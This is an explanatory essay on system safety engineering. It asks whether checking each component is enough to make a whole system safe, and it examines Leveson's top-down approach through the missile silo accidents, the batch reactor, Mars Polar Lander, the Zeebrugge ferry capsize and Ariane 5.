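# Can safety be analysed component by component? System hazards and the top-down approach to safety engineering

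## Systems, hazards and how the question arose

Safety engineering aims to prevent aircraft, chemical plants, railways, missiles and other things people build from killing or injuring anyone, damaging property or polluting their surroundings. Different people, and often different companies, design the parts of most of these systems. An obvious way to check the whole is to have the people who know each part best check that part. Safety engineers disagree about how well this works. Those in one tradition, which Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology has set out most fully, hold that safety is a property of the whole system and that the analysis has to start there. The dispute depends on a few words that engineers use more narrowly than other people do.

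### The vocabulary

A kitchen with a gas cooker can illustrate all of these terms. The Air Force Safety Agency's *Air Force System Safety Handbook* (2000) defines a **system** broadly, as people, procedures, materials, tools, equipment, facilities and software that work together on a given task. By that definition, the kitchen is a system for cooking food that includes the cook and the instructions as well as the pipes. A **component** is a part of the system with its own specification. It can be hardware, software, a person or an organisation, so the gas valve and the firm that services the cooker every year are both components. The term is relative, since the company that makes the valve regards it as a system with components of its own.

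Someone therefore has to set the **system boundary**, which separates what the designers can control from the environment they must take as given. Whoever plans the kitchen can choose the cooker, the extractor fan and the position of the vents, but cannot control whether a visitor lights a cigarette, so that lies outside the boundary.

A **loss**, or accident, is an unplanned outcome that the system's stakeholders find unacceptable, such as an explosion that burns the cook. The Air Force calls this a "mishap". A **hazard** is a state of the system that leads to a loss under some worst-case set of conditions in the environment. A kitchen full of gas and air is in such a state. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, gives a runaway reaction in a chemical plant as an industrial example. The Air Force defines a hazard more broadly, as any real or potential condition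 that can cause harm, so the worn valve, the cigarette and the gas-filled room would all count. The narrower definition is more practical because it puts hazards inside the system boundary, where a designer can do something about them.

A **failure** occurs when a component does not do what its specification requires under the conditions assumed for it, as when a valve sticks open after the cook turns it off. **Reliability** is the probability that something meets its specification over a given time under given conditions, such as a 99 per cent chance that the igniter keeps sparking through ten years of ordinary use. A **safety constraint** is a condition on behaviour that must hold to prevent a hazard. In the kitchen, gas must not flow for more than a few seconds without a flame. In Leveson's chemical plant, the pressure in the reactor must never exceed a particular value.

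An old gas cooker with no flame sensor shows how hazards, failures and losses differ. If a draught blows out a burner left on a low simmer, gas keeps flowing and the room eventually becomes hazardous, even though no component has failed. The valve is open because the cook opened it, and the burner is delivering gas at the rate its makers intended. A loss also requires a spark, and somebody may smell the gas and open a window before there is one. A failure can also occur without a hazard, as when the igniter breaks while the valve is shut. Leveson (2003), in *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering*, made both points about engineered systems generally, and added that serious accidents have happened while every component was working as specified.

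### What the question is

Suppose competent people have analysed every component of a system against its specification and found each one acceptable. Does it follow that the system is safe?

"Safe" here means that somebody with authority has examined the level of risk and accepted it. The Air Force Safety Agency treats safety this way, and acknowledges that no system is ever free of every hazardous condition. The meaning of "follow" matters more. Both sides of the dispute agree that analysing components is useful and that a safe aircraft needs good parts. They disagree about whether any safety work remains once the last component has passed. If none remains, a project can divide safety among its designers and collect the results at the end. The answer also depends heavily on where the specifications came from. An engineer who wrote "shut off the gas if the flame goes out" into the valve's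 specification had already thought about the whole kitchen, so a component check that uses this specification depends on that earlier analysis.

### Missiles in silos

The question became pressing in the United States after the Second World War, first for aircraft. Leveson, citing the safety engineer Willie Hammer, reports that the Air Force lost 7,715 aircraft between 1952 and 1966, and that 8,547 people died in them. Investigators blamed most of the accidents on pilots, but many flight engineers in industry did not believe this. In 1946 William Stieglitz had told a meeting of the Institute of Aeronautical Sciences that safety has to be designed into an aeroplane, just as performance and structural strength are. He added that not every engineer could be expected to be a safety specialist, just as not every engineer could be expected to be an expert in aerodynamics. However, when the Air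 Force began holding conferences with industry in 1954, the specialists discussed the safety of each subsystem separately: propulsion, electrical and flight control.

Early liquid-fuelled intercontinental ballistic missiles often blew up, and because they had no pilots, the explosions could not be blamed on pilot error. On the first of these programmes, Atlas and Titan, no one was specifically responsible for the safety of the whole system. Each designer, manager and engineer was responsible for the safety of his own work, as was usual at the time. The missiles were much more complex than anything the same companies had built before, and according to Leveson, many problems at the interfaces between parts went unnoticed until it was too late.

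The worst accidents involved the Atlas F, the version kept in an underground silo. Within 18 months of the fleet of 71 becoming operational, four had blown up in their silos during operational testing, or about one in eighteen. An independent source, the AllThingsAtlas Historical Center's *Site Accidents At Operational Bases*, also lists four operational Atlas F sites destroyed by explosions, three around Roswell, New Mexico, and one at Frederick, Oklahoma. The 18-month figure looks about right too, since the Air Force had activated its last Atlas squadrons by the end of December 1962, according to *The 6555th, Chapter III, Section 5*, and the Frederick silo exploded on 14 May 1964.

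One accident from this period, which Leveson quotes from a 1984 Air Force safety handbook, has become a standard illustration. An elevator carried the fuelled missile from the bottom of the silo to the surface for firing. Engineers designed the elevator's counterweights for that trip, since in a real launch the elevator would come back down empty. In an exercise, the crew raised the fuelled missile but did not fire it, and then had to lower it to drain the tanks, which no one had considered. On the first attempt with a fuelled missile, the drive mechanism held until the last five feet. The missile then fell, and the accident left a hole about 100 feet across in place of the 40-foot-wide silo.

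The handbook names neither the missile nor the base, so the case should not be counted among the four Atlas F losses. It resembles an accident at the Vandenberg test silo in California on 3 December 1960, when, according to the museum page *VAFB Operational Silo Test Facility (OSTF)*, a Titan I exploded and fell to the bottom fully loaded. It is only a guess that the two are the same event.

The counterweights handled the case their designers had in mind. The hazard was a full missile on an elevator that could not hold it on the way down, and the missile, the elevator and the exercise procedure together produced it. No one could have found it from the elevator drawings alone, because they did not show that crews would rehearse launches with live propellant. Perhaps the specification was simply poor, and an elevator engineer with some imagination would have asked what happens on the way down,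 but answering that question required knowing how the Air Force meant to run the base.

The other accidents in the same handbook had more varied causes. Five people died when a single failure in a hydraulic system brought down a 120-ton door, the kind of failure that a careful analysis of components should catch. In another silo, the oxygen concentration rose so high that a safety engineer advised stopping the test, but managers went on and a fire destroyed the missile. Launches failed because people installed gyroscopes or electrical plugs the wrong way round or skipped steps in the procedure, and because managers under schedule pressure carried on despite warning signs. The missile record therefore includes accidents that a part-by-part check would miss, but also ordinary failures and at least one case where the analysis was right and nobody acted on it.

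The investigations after these losses found safety deficiencies throughout the Atlas system. According to Leveson, fixing them would have cost so much that the government decided to retire the whole weapon and bring forward its successor, Minuteman.

### Fly-fix-fly

The missile programmes had inherited from aviation a practice that engineers called "fly-fix-fly". An aircraft flies until it crashes, investigators reconstruct the cause, designers change the part or procedure responsible, and the aircraft flies again. Over time, engineers add the fixes to standards and codes of practice. This works well where designs change slowly, and Leveson credits it with much of the good record of commercial aviation, whose engineers are conservative and whose new aircraft closely resemble earlier ones. The practice is good at preventing repeat accidents, but it requires an accident to happen first, which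 is expensive with a missile and unacceptable with a nuclear warhead. It also directs attention to whatever has gone wrong before. In 1999 a Titan IV rocket put a Milstar military satellite into a useless orbit, at a cost of $800 million for the satellite and $433 million for the launcher. The programme's risk analysis had considered only the problems of earlier launches. It rated the preparation of software constants, a critical factor in the loss, as low risk because that step had never caused problems before.

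Late safety fixes cost money even when no new accident follows. The Air Force Safety Agency estimates that 66 safety changes to the F-14 fighter cost at least $110 million between 1973 and 1982. The contractor's whole system safety programme for the same aircraft cost about $5 million over ten years.

### From the 1962 specification to MIL-STD-882

The alternative was to make someone responsible for finding hazards before anything flew. In April 1962 the Air Force's Ballistic Systems Division published BSD Exhibit 62-41, the first military specification on system safety. It applied only to ballistic missiles, and only from initial design to installation and checkout. It required contractors to analyse and classify hazards systematically, follow a set order of preference among remedies, and submit a safety plan and their procedures for the Air Force's approval. They also had to settle requirements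 and responsibilities at the interfaces, where the earlier programmes had gone wrong. That autumn the director of the Minuteman programme made system safety a contract deliverable.

A successor specification, MIL-S-38130, extended the scheme to aircraft, spacecraft and electronic systems in September 1963. It required analyses of both failure modes and how the subsystems fit together. The revision of June 1966 added a broad study of hazards at the concept stage, before there were detailed parts to examine. According to the Air Force Safety Agency, this revision also introduced the aim of ensuring that "normal operation of subsystem cannot degrade the safety of another subsystem". The Air Force was therefore asking its contractors to consider hazards from subsystems that were working properly.

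On 15 July 1969 the Defense Department's *System safety program for systems and associated subsystems and equipment, requirements for* (1969), known to engineers as MIL-STD-882, replaced that specification. It covered all the armed services and the full life of a system, and later versions remained the main American reference for the discipline. NASA's safety work had mostly been about protecting industrial workers until the Apollo fire of 1967, which killed three astronauts. The agency then hired the aviation safety pioneer Jerome Lederer, who built a programme modelled largely on the military one.

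It is hard to tell whether all this made weapons safer. Through 1981 the Navy's F-14, whose airframe had a formal system safety programme, had 5.77 accidents from material failure per 100,000 flying hours, compared with 9.52 for the older F-4, which had no such programme. The Air Force Safety Agency itself warns that this proves little, since the two aircraft differed in technology, contractors and operating environment. The figures also exclude accidents in which no material failed, which are the ones of most interest here.

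The new discipline still analysed individual components. In one success the agency reports, a safety engineer on the Pave Low helicopter started with a single circuit and traced the effects of its failure up to the whole aircraft. He found that a loss of voltage in the radar would command the aircraft to fly at zero altitude, with no warning to the pilot. Two other aircraft types used the same radar system, and all three stopped flying certain low-level missions until engineers had corrected it.

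### Two answers

Engineers have since given two answers to whether acceptable components make a safe system. The first is yes, if the work on the components is good enough. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson (2011) describes the assumption behind this answer but rejects it for modern systems. The assumption is that accidents come from component failures, so engineers can prevent them by making components highly reliable or by planning for the failures that remain. Commercial aviation has long taken roughly this approach. Engineers trace each hazard to the components involved and set every component a reliability target so that the aircraft as a whole meets the regulator's required failure rate.

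The second answer is no. On this view, interactions between parts can put a system in a hazardous state even when every part works as intended. Engineers therefore have to identify the hazards of the whole system first, turn them into safety constraints, and only then work out what each component must do. Leveson regards this as a return to the ideas of the missile engineers, which she thinks reliability engineering later displaced. She grants that the first answer worked well enough for the simpler electromechanical systems of the past, and in her 2026 paper she still includes component failures among the things to control. Both sides want engineers to analyse the parts, but they disagree about whether that analysis can come first and whether it can ever be enough.

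## Accidents in which no component failed

Leveson's case against part-by-part analysis starts with the claim that high reliability is "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety", which challenges the assumption that accidents come from component failures. Parts can break, even often, without creating a hazard, and a system can get into a hazardous state while every part meets its specification. Logically, one real example of each would be enough to establish the claim, but the standard examples are messier than most retellings suggest, and the details affect how much they prove.

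### The batch reactor

The best-known example comes from Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at the British chemical company ICI. Leveson takes it from his *Human Problems With Computer Control* (1982). Kletz had already told it in an ICI safety newsletter of October 1981, IChemE's *Black Boxes and Accident Investigations*, with a detail that Leveson's versions leave out.

At another company's plant, a computer controlled a batch chemical reactor. It regulated the flow of catalyst into the reactor and the flow of cooling water to a reflux condenser, which removes heat by turning vapour from the reaction back into liquid. It also received signals from sensors around the plant. The programmers had been told that if any fault occurred, the computer should sound an alarm and leave all the controls as they were.

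One day the computer had just added the catalyst and started to increase the flow of cooling water when it received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil. It sounded the alarm and froze the controls, so the water stayed at a low flow while the reaction went on producing heat. The operators heard the alarm and went to find out why the oil was low. By the time they found that nothing was wrong with the gearbox, the reactor had overheated, the relief valve had lifted, and the contents of the reactor had escaped into the atmosphere.

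Almost every part did its job. The catalyst valve let in the catalyst and the water valve held its position, both on command. The computer followed its instruction exactly, and the relief valve opened under excess pressure, as intended. Leveson concludes in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) that no component failed and that more reliable components would not have prevented the loss.

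According to Kletz's newsletter, the oil level was normal and the signal was false. A sensor that reports low oil when there is plenty does not meet any sensible specification, so one component probably did fail, and a better sensor would have prevented the accident that day. But a real oil leak at the same moment would also have made the computer hold the water flow constant, as would any other minor fault it could detect. The gearbox oil had nothing to do with cooling the reactor, and the false signal was dangerous only because the computer responded to it correctly. An engineer who examined the oil sensor alone could reasonably have concluded that a false reading would, at worst, lead to an unnecessary check of the gearbox.

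In her 2003 white paper, Leveson points out that engineers who had foreseen this sequence would simply have made the computer open the water valve before the catalyst valve. The change works because a freeze can then never catch the reactor with catalyst but too little water:

| When the controls freeze | Catalyst first | Water first |
|---|---|---|
| Before either step | No reaction | No reaction |
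| Between the two steps | Reaction with too little cooling | Cooling with no reaction |
| After both steps | Reaction with cooling | Reaction with cooling |

This change requires the water to reach full flow before any catalyst goes in. It makes no part more reliable, and the oil sensor can still give false alarms. It also deals with only one moment in the batch, and a freeze later on could cause different trouble. Kletz drew the broader lesson that designers should consider every fault separately for every mode of operation, because the right response during start-up may be wrong an hour later.

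The people responsible for the plant had carried out a HAZOP-type study, in which a team works through possible deviations from normal operation. According to Kletz, they knew too little about how the computer worked and regarded it as a "black box" that would do whatever they wanted. He suspected that "faults of analysis" like this one were a more serious hazard of computer control than faults in the equipment or the program.

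### Mars Polar Lander

NASA's Mars Polar Lander reached Mars on 3 December 1999 and was never heard from again. It sent no data during its descent, so the cause of the loss is uncertain. The *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), by a review board at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which managed the mission, found little doubt that the engines had shut down too early. An independent review, SpaceNews' *Mars Program Independent Assessment Team*, named the same probable cause but also listed alternatives, such as the parachute falling onto the lander.

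Each of the lander's three legs had a magnetic sensor that signalled contact with the ground. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or the lander might tip over, so the software was supposed to cut them as soon as any sensor signalled contact. To guard against brief false signals, it read each sensor every 10 milliseconds and counted a touchdown only after two positive readings in a row.

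The legs unfolded at an altitude of about 1,500 metres, while the lander was still hanging from its parachute. The jolt typically made the sensors give a false signal, which in tests lasted between 5 and 33 milliseconds on average. A signal of 20 milliseconds or more would produce two positive readings, and one between 10 and 20 milliseconds might. After two positive readings, the software stored "touchdown" for that leg and never cleared it. At 40 metres, when the radar allowed the software to act on a landing, it first checked whether the sensors were stuck, but the jolt was long over and they were reading normally. The software then acted on the stored touchdown and cut the engines. The lander would have hit the surface at about 22 metres per second (50 miles per hour). After the loss, engineers twice unfolded the legs of the next lander, planned for 2001, in a vacuum chamber at Martian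 temperatures. JPL reported that both times, at least one leg gave a signal long enough to shut down the engines.

The sensors were not broken. They characteristically gave this brief signal, as the engineers who tested them knew. The requirements for the whole spacecraft prohibited using the sensor data until the lander was 12 metres above the surface (later changed to 40), but this rule was left out of the software specification. The specification required the software to check the sensors throughout the descent and to signal a landing after two consecutive positive readings from a good sensor. The program did this, so it met its own specification but violated the requirement for the whole spacecraft. Engineers had started the readings early to keep the processor load constant, because sudden changes in load had caused problems on other missions.

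People working on the lander missed several chances to notice the problem. A test on 16 June 1997 showed the false signals, but the engineer responsible for the sensors did not attend the software reviews, including the review of the touchdown code two weeks later. In June 1998 technicians unfolded the legs with the flight software running, but a mistake in a wiring drawing meant that no sensor signals got through. They corrected the wiring and checked it by pushing up on the footpads by hand, but they did not unfold the legs again. Shortly before the landing, a team of more than 50 JPL experts listed a premature touchdown signal in a fault tree, a diagram of the ways the landing could go wrong, but the software description they received from Lockheed Martin, which built the lander, left them with no concerns. The error, which was fixed by adding one line of code, surfaced only after the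 loss, when a test engineer working on the 2001 lander pressed a touchdown button too early, let go, and was surprised to see the engines shut down prematurely.

Components that meet their specifications can together produce a hazard, and this accident is a better example of that than the reactor. Nobody could have found the problem by studying the sensor alone or by comparing the program with the software specification. The engineers had considered the whole system. They had written a correct rule for the whole spacecraft and later recorded a justified concern, but the rule did not reach the programmers, and the information that would have confirmed the concern did not reach the experts.

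### Operators and organisations

People are components too, and they can interact badly with machines that do exactly what their designers intended. Kletz describes a plant computer that printed a long list of alarms after a power failure. The designers had assumed that the operator would immediately press a button to shut the plant down. Instead, he watched the list print and wondered what to do. Kletz did not blame him, because a person with too much information may do nothing. The computer worked as programmed, and the mistake was the designers' assumption about how someone would react to the list.

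In her 2026 paper, Leveson mentions a much larger accident of a similar kind, the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk in the Netherlands. Designers had deliberately included features in the process control software that made the reaction harder for operators to control. These designers got the features they wanted, whereas the lander's programmers had lost a requirement. Leveson writes that the explosion did not happen "simply because of component failures", so some components may also have failed. The case therefore shows that intended behaviour can contribute to an accident, but not that it was enough on its own to cause this one.

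The British ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized in 1987 as it left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open, killing 193 passengers and crew. Leveson, drawing on an analysis by the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, uses the capsize to show how separate organisational decisions can combine to cause an accident. The ship was not on its usual route. The loading ramp at Zeebrugge could serve only one car deck at a time and could not reach the upper one at high spring tides, so crews filled the forward ballast tanks to lower the bow. The ship's designers had left the car deck open from end to end so that vehicles could drive on and off easily, which also let water run freely from one side to the other. The captain could not see the doors from the wheelhouse, and no indicator light told him whether they were shut.

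The assistant boatswain was supposed to close the doors, and the first officer was supposed to stay on deck until he had. That day the assistant boatswain was asleep in his cabin, and the first officer went back to the wheelhouse early to keep to the schedule, as officers often did. The ferry sailed with the doors open, water came in over the car deck, and when the ship turned, the water moved to one side and tipped it over. A few years earlier, a sister ship had sailed from Dover to Zeebrugge with its doors open and arrived without incident. The accident report speculated that speed and shallow water made the difference, because without them people on the car deck would probably have had time to notice the open doors and close them.

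Leveson says that the people responsible for ship design, harbour design, cargo, passengers, timetables and operations each decided "reliably" given the information they had, without knowing how their decisions affected the others. This is plausible for the designers and schedulers, but the assistant boatswain had one clear task and did not do it, so this accident did involve a component failure. Even so, a ship on which one sleeping crewman can lead to 193 deaths has a problem that no one would find by assessing the crewman. A light in the wheelhouse or dividers on the car deck might have made his lapse survivable without making him more reliable.

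### Unreliable but safe, reliable but unsafe

Components can also fail without making anyone less safe. Leveson's example is a fail-safe system, which goes into a safe state when something in it breaks. Suppose a gas cooker has a flame sensor and a valve that springs shut whenever the sensor's signal disappears. A sensor that broke every few months would make the cooker annoying to use, but it would not fill the kitchen with gas. The spring does have to work, so a fail-safe design usually still depends on a few parts being reliable. The system also needs a safe state to go to. A nuclear power plant can usually shut down, but an aircraft in flight often cannot switch off the system that is causing trouble.

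Human unreliability can even prevent accidents. An operator who ignores the written procedure is unreliable, in that he departs from his specification, but operators have often avoided accidents this way because the procedure was unsafe in the circumstances. Leveson contrasts them with the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where the accident happened because they did what they had been trained to do.

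A whole system can also be reliable without being safe. Leveson's example is a chemical plant that reliably makes its product while occasionally, or even continually, releasing toxic material into the surroundings. The plant's mission is to produce chemicals, and not poisoning the neighbours is a constraint on how it does so. If the plant's specification prohibited toxic releases, every release would count as unreliability, but somebody would first have to identify the hazard and write that constraint into the specification.

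Making something more reliable can also make its failures worse. Leveson gives the example of a tank. A stronger tank ruptures less often, but the pressure inside may be higher when it does, causing more damage. Suppose the stronger tank ruptures a tenth as often and each rupture does four times as much damage. The average damage over many years falls to 40 per cent of its previous level, so the tank is safer as well as more reliable. But if each rupture does twenty times as much damage, perhaps because the blast now reaches the control room, the average damage doubles. An engineer cannot distinguish these two cases from the rupture rate alone. The greater damage also depends on the pressure continuing to rise until the tank gives way. If corrosion makes both tanks burst at their normal working pressure, the extra strength does not make the rupture more violent.

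Safety and reliability conflict more directly in nuclear weapons. Apart from not building the bomb, the most effective protections against accidental detonation also make it less likely to detonate when intended.

### Did something fail after all?

A natural objection is that the requirements or the design did fail in these accidents. The people who investigated the loss of Mars Polar Lander often spoke this way. Spaceflight Now quotes Thomas Young, who led the independent review: "the underlying cause is inadequate software design and systems tests". JPL's report calls the problem a software error. When an engineer can point to the sentence missing from the specification, it seems odd to say that nothing failed.

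Leveson attributes these accidents to errors in the system design, but she rejects the idea that a component failed, because she judges failure against the component's own specification. If a driver brakes too late and hits the car in front, we would not normally say that the brakes failed, because they worked as designed, even though that was not enough to stop the car in time.

In her 2026 paper she goes further and says that software does not "fail" unless the computer hardware it runs on does. This seems too strong if a failure is any departure from a specification, because programs often depart from theirs. Mars Polar Lander's software, for example, was supposed to switch from the receiving equipment in use to a backup if no command arrived from Earth for a set period. JPL found that a logic error would have prevented the switch if the equipment had broken during the descent. The requirement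 was much the same as on other planetary missions, but the code did not meet it. A reviewer could have found this error from the specification and the program alone, although the actual reviewers did not. The same reviewer would have found nothing wrong with the touchdown software, because that program matched its specification.

If "failure" also covers bad requirements, the claim that accidents come from failures becomes almost impossible to refute, since any accident is evidence that some requirement should have been different. The claim also becomes much less useful to the engineer responsible for a single part. She must now make sure that the part's specification is right for the system, which she cannot do by comparing the part with its specification. At the chemical plant, she would have to know that the catalyst went in before the water reached full flow, and that the reactor could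 overheat in the time it took someone to check a gearbox. On the lander, she would have to compare the leg test results with the code. Even under the wider definition, then, finding the fault requires looking beyond the component's specification.

Component testing is still useful. JPL concluded that a unit test, which checks one piece of software by itself, would have caught the touchdown error if the software requirements had included protection against the false leg signals. Someone would first have had to use knowledge of the legs to write that requirement.

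### How common such accidents are

Leveson holds that accidents from interactions among working components are growing in number and importance, mainly because computers allow designs with more interactions than anyone can foresee or test. She also says that many losses still result from component failures. Both statements may well be right, but the reactor, lander and ferry cases do not show what share of accidents happen without a component failure, because safety writers chose them to illustrate a point.

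Counting would be difficult even with a fair sample, because many accidents do not fall neatly into one category. The 2005 explosion at the Texas City oil refinery involved alarms and level sensors that did not work, but also an undersized blowdown drum (a vessel meant to catch discharged liquid), poor procedures, misleading information in the control room, and trailers parked too close to a dangerous unit. Someone counting component failures could include Texas City because of the sensors. Leveson attributes most of the failures there to inadequate maintenance and puts more weight on design and management, so the two would report different shares of accidents caused by component failure from the same files.

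Leveson claims that most software-related losses come from errors in the requirements rather than from programs that depart from them. If that is right, checking programs against their specifications will miss the main way software contributes to accidents. The claim does not establish how many accidents involve software.

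## In what sense safety is a property of the whole

At the chemical plant and on the Mars lander, parts that did what their specifications required produced a hazard together. That might only mean that somebody wrote poor specifications. Leveson's explanation is more general. She calls safety an "emergent property", one that belongs to the whole system and depends on how its parts interact. People use "emergent" loosely, however, and applied to safety it could mean any of these claims:

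- Irreducibility: nobody could work out whether a system is safe from its parts, even with complete knowledge of the parts and how they are connected.
- Separate verdicts: nobody could work it out from a list of verdicts on the parts, if the inspectors looked at each part alone.
- Complexity: somebody with complete knowledge could work it out in principle, but for a real system the task is too big.

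The separate-verdicts claim concerns a manager who learns only that inspectors found the valve, the pump and the software each acceptable. These verdicts leave out almost everything the inspectors learned about the parts, so the claim can be true even if nothing about the system is mysterious.

### Who defends which claim

Leveson argues for the separate-verdicts claim, though some of her language suggests irreducibility. She says that nobody can tell whether a plant is acceptably safe by examining one valve, and that the "safety of the valve" is meaningless until someone says where the valve is. She adds the complexity claim as support, since she thinks many modern systems are too complex to analyse completely. She does write that some properties at each level of complexity are "irreducible", and that the shape of an apple has no meaning at the level of its cells, but she also says that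 the cells can eventually explain the shape.

*Emergence in Cyber-Physical Systems-of-Systems (CPSoSs)*, by the computer engineer Hermann Kopetz, Bondavalli and colleagues, studies independent computer-controlled systems that people have linked together. They call a phenomenon emergent if explaining it takes concepts that do not apply to the parts in isolation. Emergent properties of these systems do not reduce to the isolated parts, because they also depend on how a designer has made the parts interact. This comes close to the separate-verdicts claim. They accept the complexity claim but reject irreducibility for engineered systems, because they consider the behaviour of such systems explainable in principle. One of their examples is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones share index lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes. Six years later nobody had reconstructed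 the cause, partly because there was no detailed record of the order of trades and other events.

John Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, is more sceptical of emergence. In *On Emergent Misbehavior*, he suspects that it is "more glitter than substance". He thinks complex systems surprise engineers because the engineers did not know everything the parts could do, how the parts would interact, or what they themselves would want from the finished system. Once somebody explains the behaviour, he no longer counts it as emergent. This is the complexity claim, but he also accepts the separate-verdicts claim as a description of present practice. In *Composition of Critical Properties*, he observes that no component makes an aeroplane safe, although a single component can easily make it unsafe.

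None of them, then, defends irreducibility for engineered systems. If it were true, Leveson's top-down method would fail, because engineers can work back from a hazard to what each component must do only if the components' combined behaviour determines whether the hazard occurs.

The case against part-by-part analysis depends only on the separate-verdicts claim. If that claim is true, some safety work remains after every component has passed inspection, however good the inspectors are. If the complexity claim is also true, the remaining work is harder. But the complexity claim could not support the case alone, because better computers and theories might make it false.

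A computer problem called deadlock illustrates the difference. Kopetz and colleagues describe a seat reservation system in which each program needs exclusive use of two records, one for money and one for seats. Some programs lock the money record first and others lock the seat record first. If one of each kind starts at about the same time, each can hold the record that the other needs, and both wait forever. Programs of the same kind run together without trouble. Deadlock surprised the engineers who first saw it, but researchers had explained it fully by about 1970, and students now learn how to prevent it. Deadlock is no longer complex, but nobody can approve one of these programs by reading it alone, because whether it can deadlock depends on the order in which the other programs lock the records.

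Kopetz and colleagues add that deadlock is not predictable "even in theory", because when two programs request a lock at exactly the same moment, nobody can say which will get it. This limits predictions of when a deadlock will happen, but an engineer can still establish that one is possible, which is what a safety analysis requires.

The safety consultant John Stoop (2016), in *Safety*, has a different objection to calling safety emergent. He takes the word to mean that safety appears only in operation, and argues that it is mainly an inherent property, which designers build in from the concept stage. His example is the stall, in which a wing meets the air at too steep an angle and stops producing enough lift. Every fixed-wing aircraft has this hazard before it first flies. This is a good argument against waiting for operation to reveal hazards, but it does not count against the separate-verdicts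 claim, since designers can consider the whole system at the concept stage too. Stoop also recommends that large railway projects have an architect with top-down oversight.

### Two traffic lights

A crossing with two traffic lights is enough to prove the separate-verdicts claim. One light controls the main road and the other controls the side road. Ignoring amber, each light is either red or green, and of the four combinations, only green-green is hazardous.

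Suppose an engineer writes a rule for each light that mentions only that light's own colour. The rule for the main road permits a set of colours, A, and the rule for the side road permits a set, B. Any colour in A can then occur with any colour in B, so the permitted combinations form the product of the two sets, written A × B. To let each road move at some time, the rules must permit both green-red and red-green. A and B must therefore each contain both red and green, which means A × B also contains green-green.

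| Main road may show | Side road may show | Permitted combinations (main-side) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red or green | Red or green | All four | Cars can collide |
| Red or green | Red only | Red-red, green-red | Side road never moves |
| Red only | Red or green | Red-red, red-green | Main road never moves |
| Red only | Red only | Red-red | Nobody moves |

Rules that keep one light always green do not help, because the other light must then always be red. The three safe combinations are not the product of a set of states for one light and a set for the other, so no pair of separate rules can permit exactly those three.

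Safety verdicts on individual components also cannot determine whether the whole system is safe. Suppose that every traffic light is green for 30 seconds and then red for 30 seconds. At one crossing the two lights take turns, and at another they turn green together. An inspector who examines each light alone finds the same behaviour at both crossings and must give the same verdicts. Only the first crossing is safe, so no method of combining the verdicts can be right about both.

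An engineer could get round this with clocks, letting the main road be green only in even minutes and the side road only in odd minutes. Each rule then concerns a single light, both roads move, and the lights are never green together. But someone has to consider both roads to divide up the time, and the two clocks must agree. If one runs a minute slow, each light still follows its rule by its own clock, but both are green at once and cars can collide. Agreement between clocks is one of Kopetz and colleagues' examples of an emergent property. A group of clocks can keep a common time even when one is faulty, by exchanging readings and correcting themselves, but this takes at least four clocks.

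Many hazards, like green-green, arise from a combination of states. In the batch reactor, whether catalyst could flow safely depended on the water. But some hazards can be checked one part at a time. The crossing is safe from electric shock from the traffic lights' metal casings when neither casing is live, and an inspector can check each casing separately. The separate-verdicts claim is that part-by-part checking fails for some hazards, and nobody can tell which ones without first asking what could go wrong at the crossing.

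Checking parts in pairs is better, but it may not be enough either. Rushby considers three components, A, B and C. Engineers verify that A and B together have one required property, and that A and C together have another. When they connect all three, A and B can lose the first property because C affects how they interact. For example, C might break down and flood a shared data line with messages. A and B behave correctly, and C still does everything the engineers verified about it, but the proof about A and B assumed that nothing else would interfere. *Controlling interactions between components*, guidance on autonomous systems from the University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy, requires developers to manage such interactions, but its entry on how to demonstrate this is "To be determined".

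Even the list of safe combinations at the crossing is a simplification. It allows the lights to switch directly from green-red to red-green, which could kill a cyclist who entered on green and is still in the middle. A designer who foresees this problem can fix it by keeping both lights red for a few seconds. Rushby calls this kind of omission an unanticipated requirement, and considers such requirements hard to avoid in complicated systems because every analysis simplifies the real system.

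### The same software on two rockets

Whether even a single part is safe can depend on the system it is used in. The Ariane 5 rocket broke up on its first flight, on 4 June 1996, after engineers reused guidance software that had worked well on Ariane 4.

The software belonged to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the fault was in a function that aligns the system before launch and produces meaningful results only while the rocket is on the ground. On Ariane 4, this function kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off, which let the launch team restart a countdown stopped in its last few seconds without waiting 45 minutes or more for a new alignment. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need it, but the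 engineers kept it, presumably because they did not want to change software that worked.

The function calculated a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity and converted it to a format that cannot hold values above 32,767. The engineers had found seven variables that might overflow in conversions like this. They protected only four, to keep the processor's workload below 80 per cent. They left the other three unprotected because they believed these were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. This was true of the number related to horizontal velocity on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast.

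Ariane 5 carried two identical inertial reference systems, one active and one backup. About 37 seconds after the main engine ignited, the number overflowed in the backup and its processor shut down, as the specification required after any such error. The active system did the same about 0.05 seconds later. It then sent diagnostic data to the main computer, which treated the data as flight measurements and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go. The rocket turned sharply and aerodynamic forces tore it apart.

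The supplier had followed its specification, which did not include the Ariane 5 trajectory because the project partners had agreed to leave it out. The engineers had planned to include the real inertial reference systems in simulations of the whole flight, but in 1992 they decided to use software models instead, partly because they considered the equipment fully qualified on its own. The Inquiry Board accepted their arguments as technically valid, but saw "a definite risk" in relying on separate qualification or on previous use on Ariane 4.

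Whether to spend scarce processor time on protecting the velocity variable depended on what values it could reach, and nobody could work that out from the software alone. One could argue that the software was bad and unsafe on Ariane 4 too, since the Inquiry Board criticised features that a reviewer could have questioned without knowing the trajectory. Shutting down the processor makes sense after a random hardware fault, when a healthy backup can take over, but not after a design error that both units share. The Board also doubted that the alignment function should ever run after lift-off.

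The accident does not support irreducibility, and it gives little support to the complexity claim. If the supplier had fed the equipment simulated signals based on the predicted flight, the test would have exposed the problem. The people testing the component needed a fact about the rocket that others on the project already had. ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996) lists better communication among its remedies, with equipment engineers explaining how each item behaves, including when it fails, and system engineers explaining how they will use it in flight.

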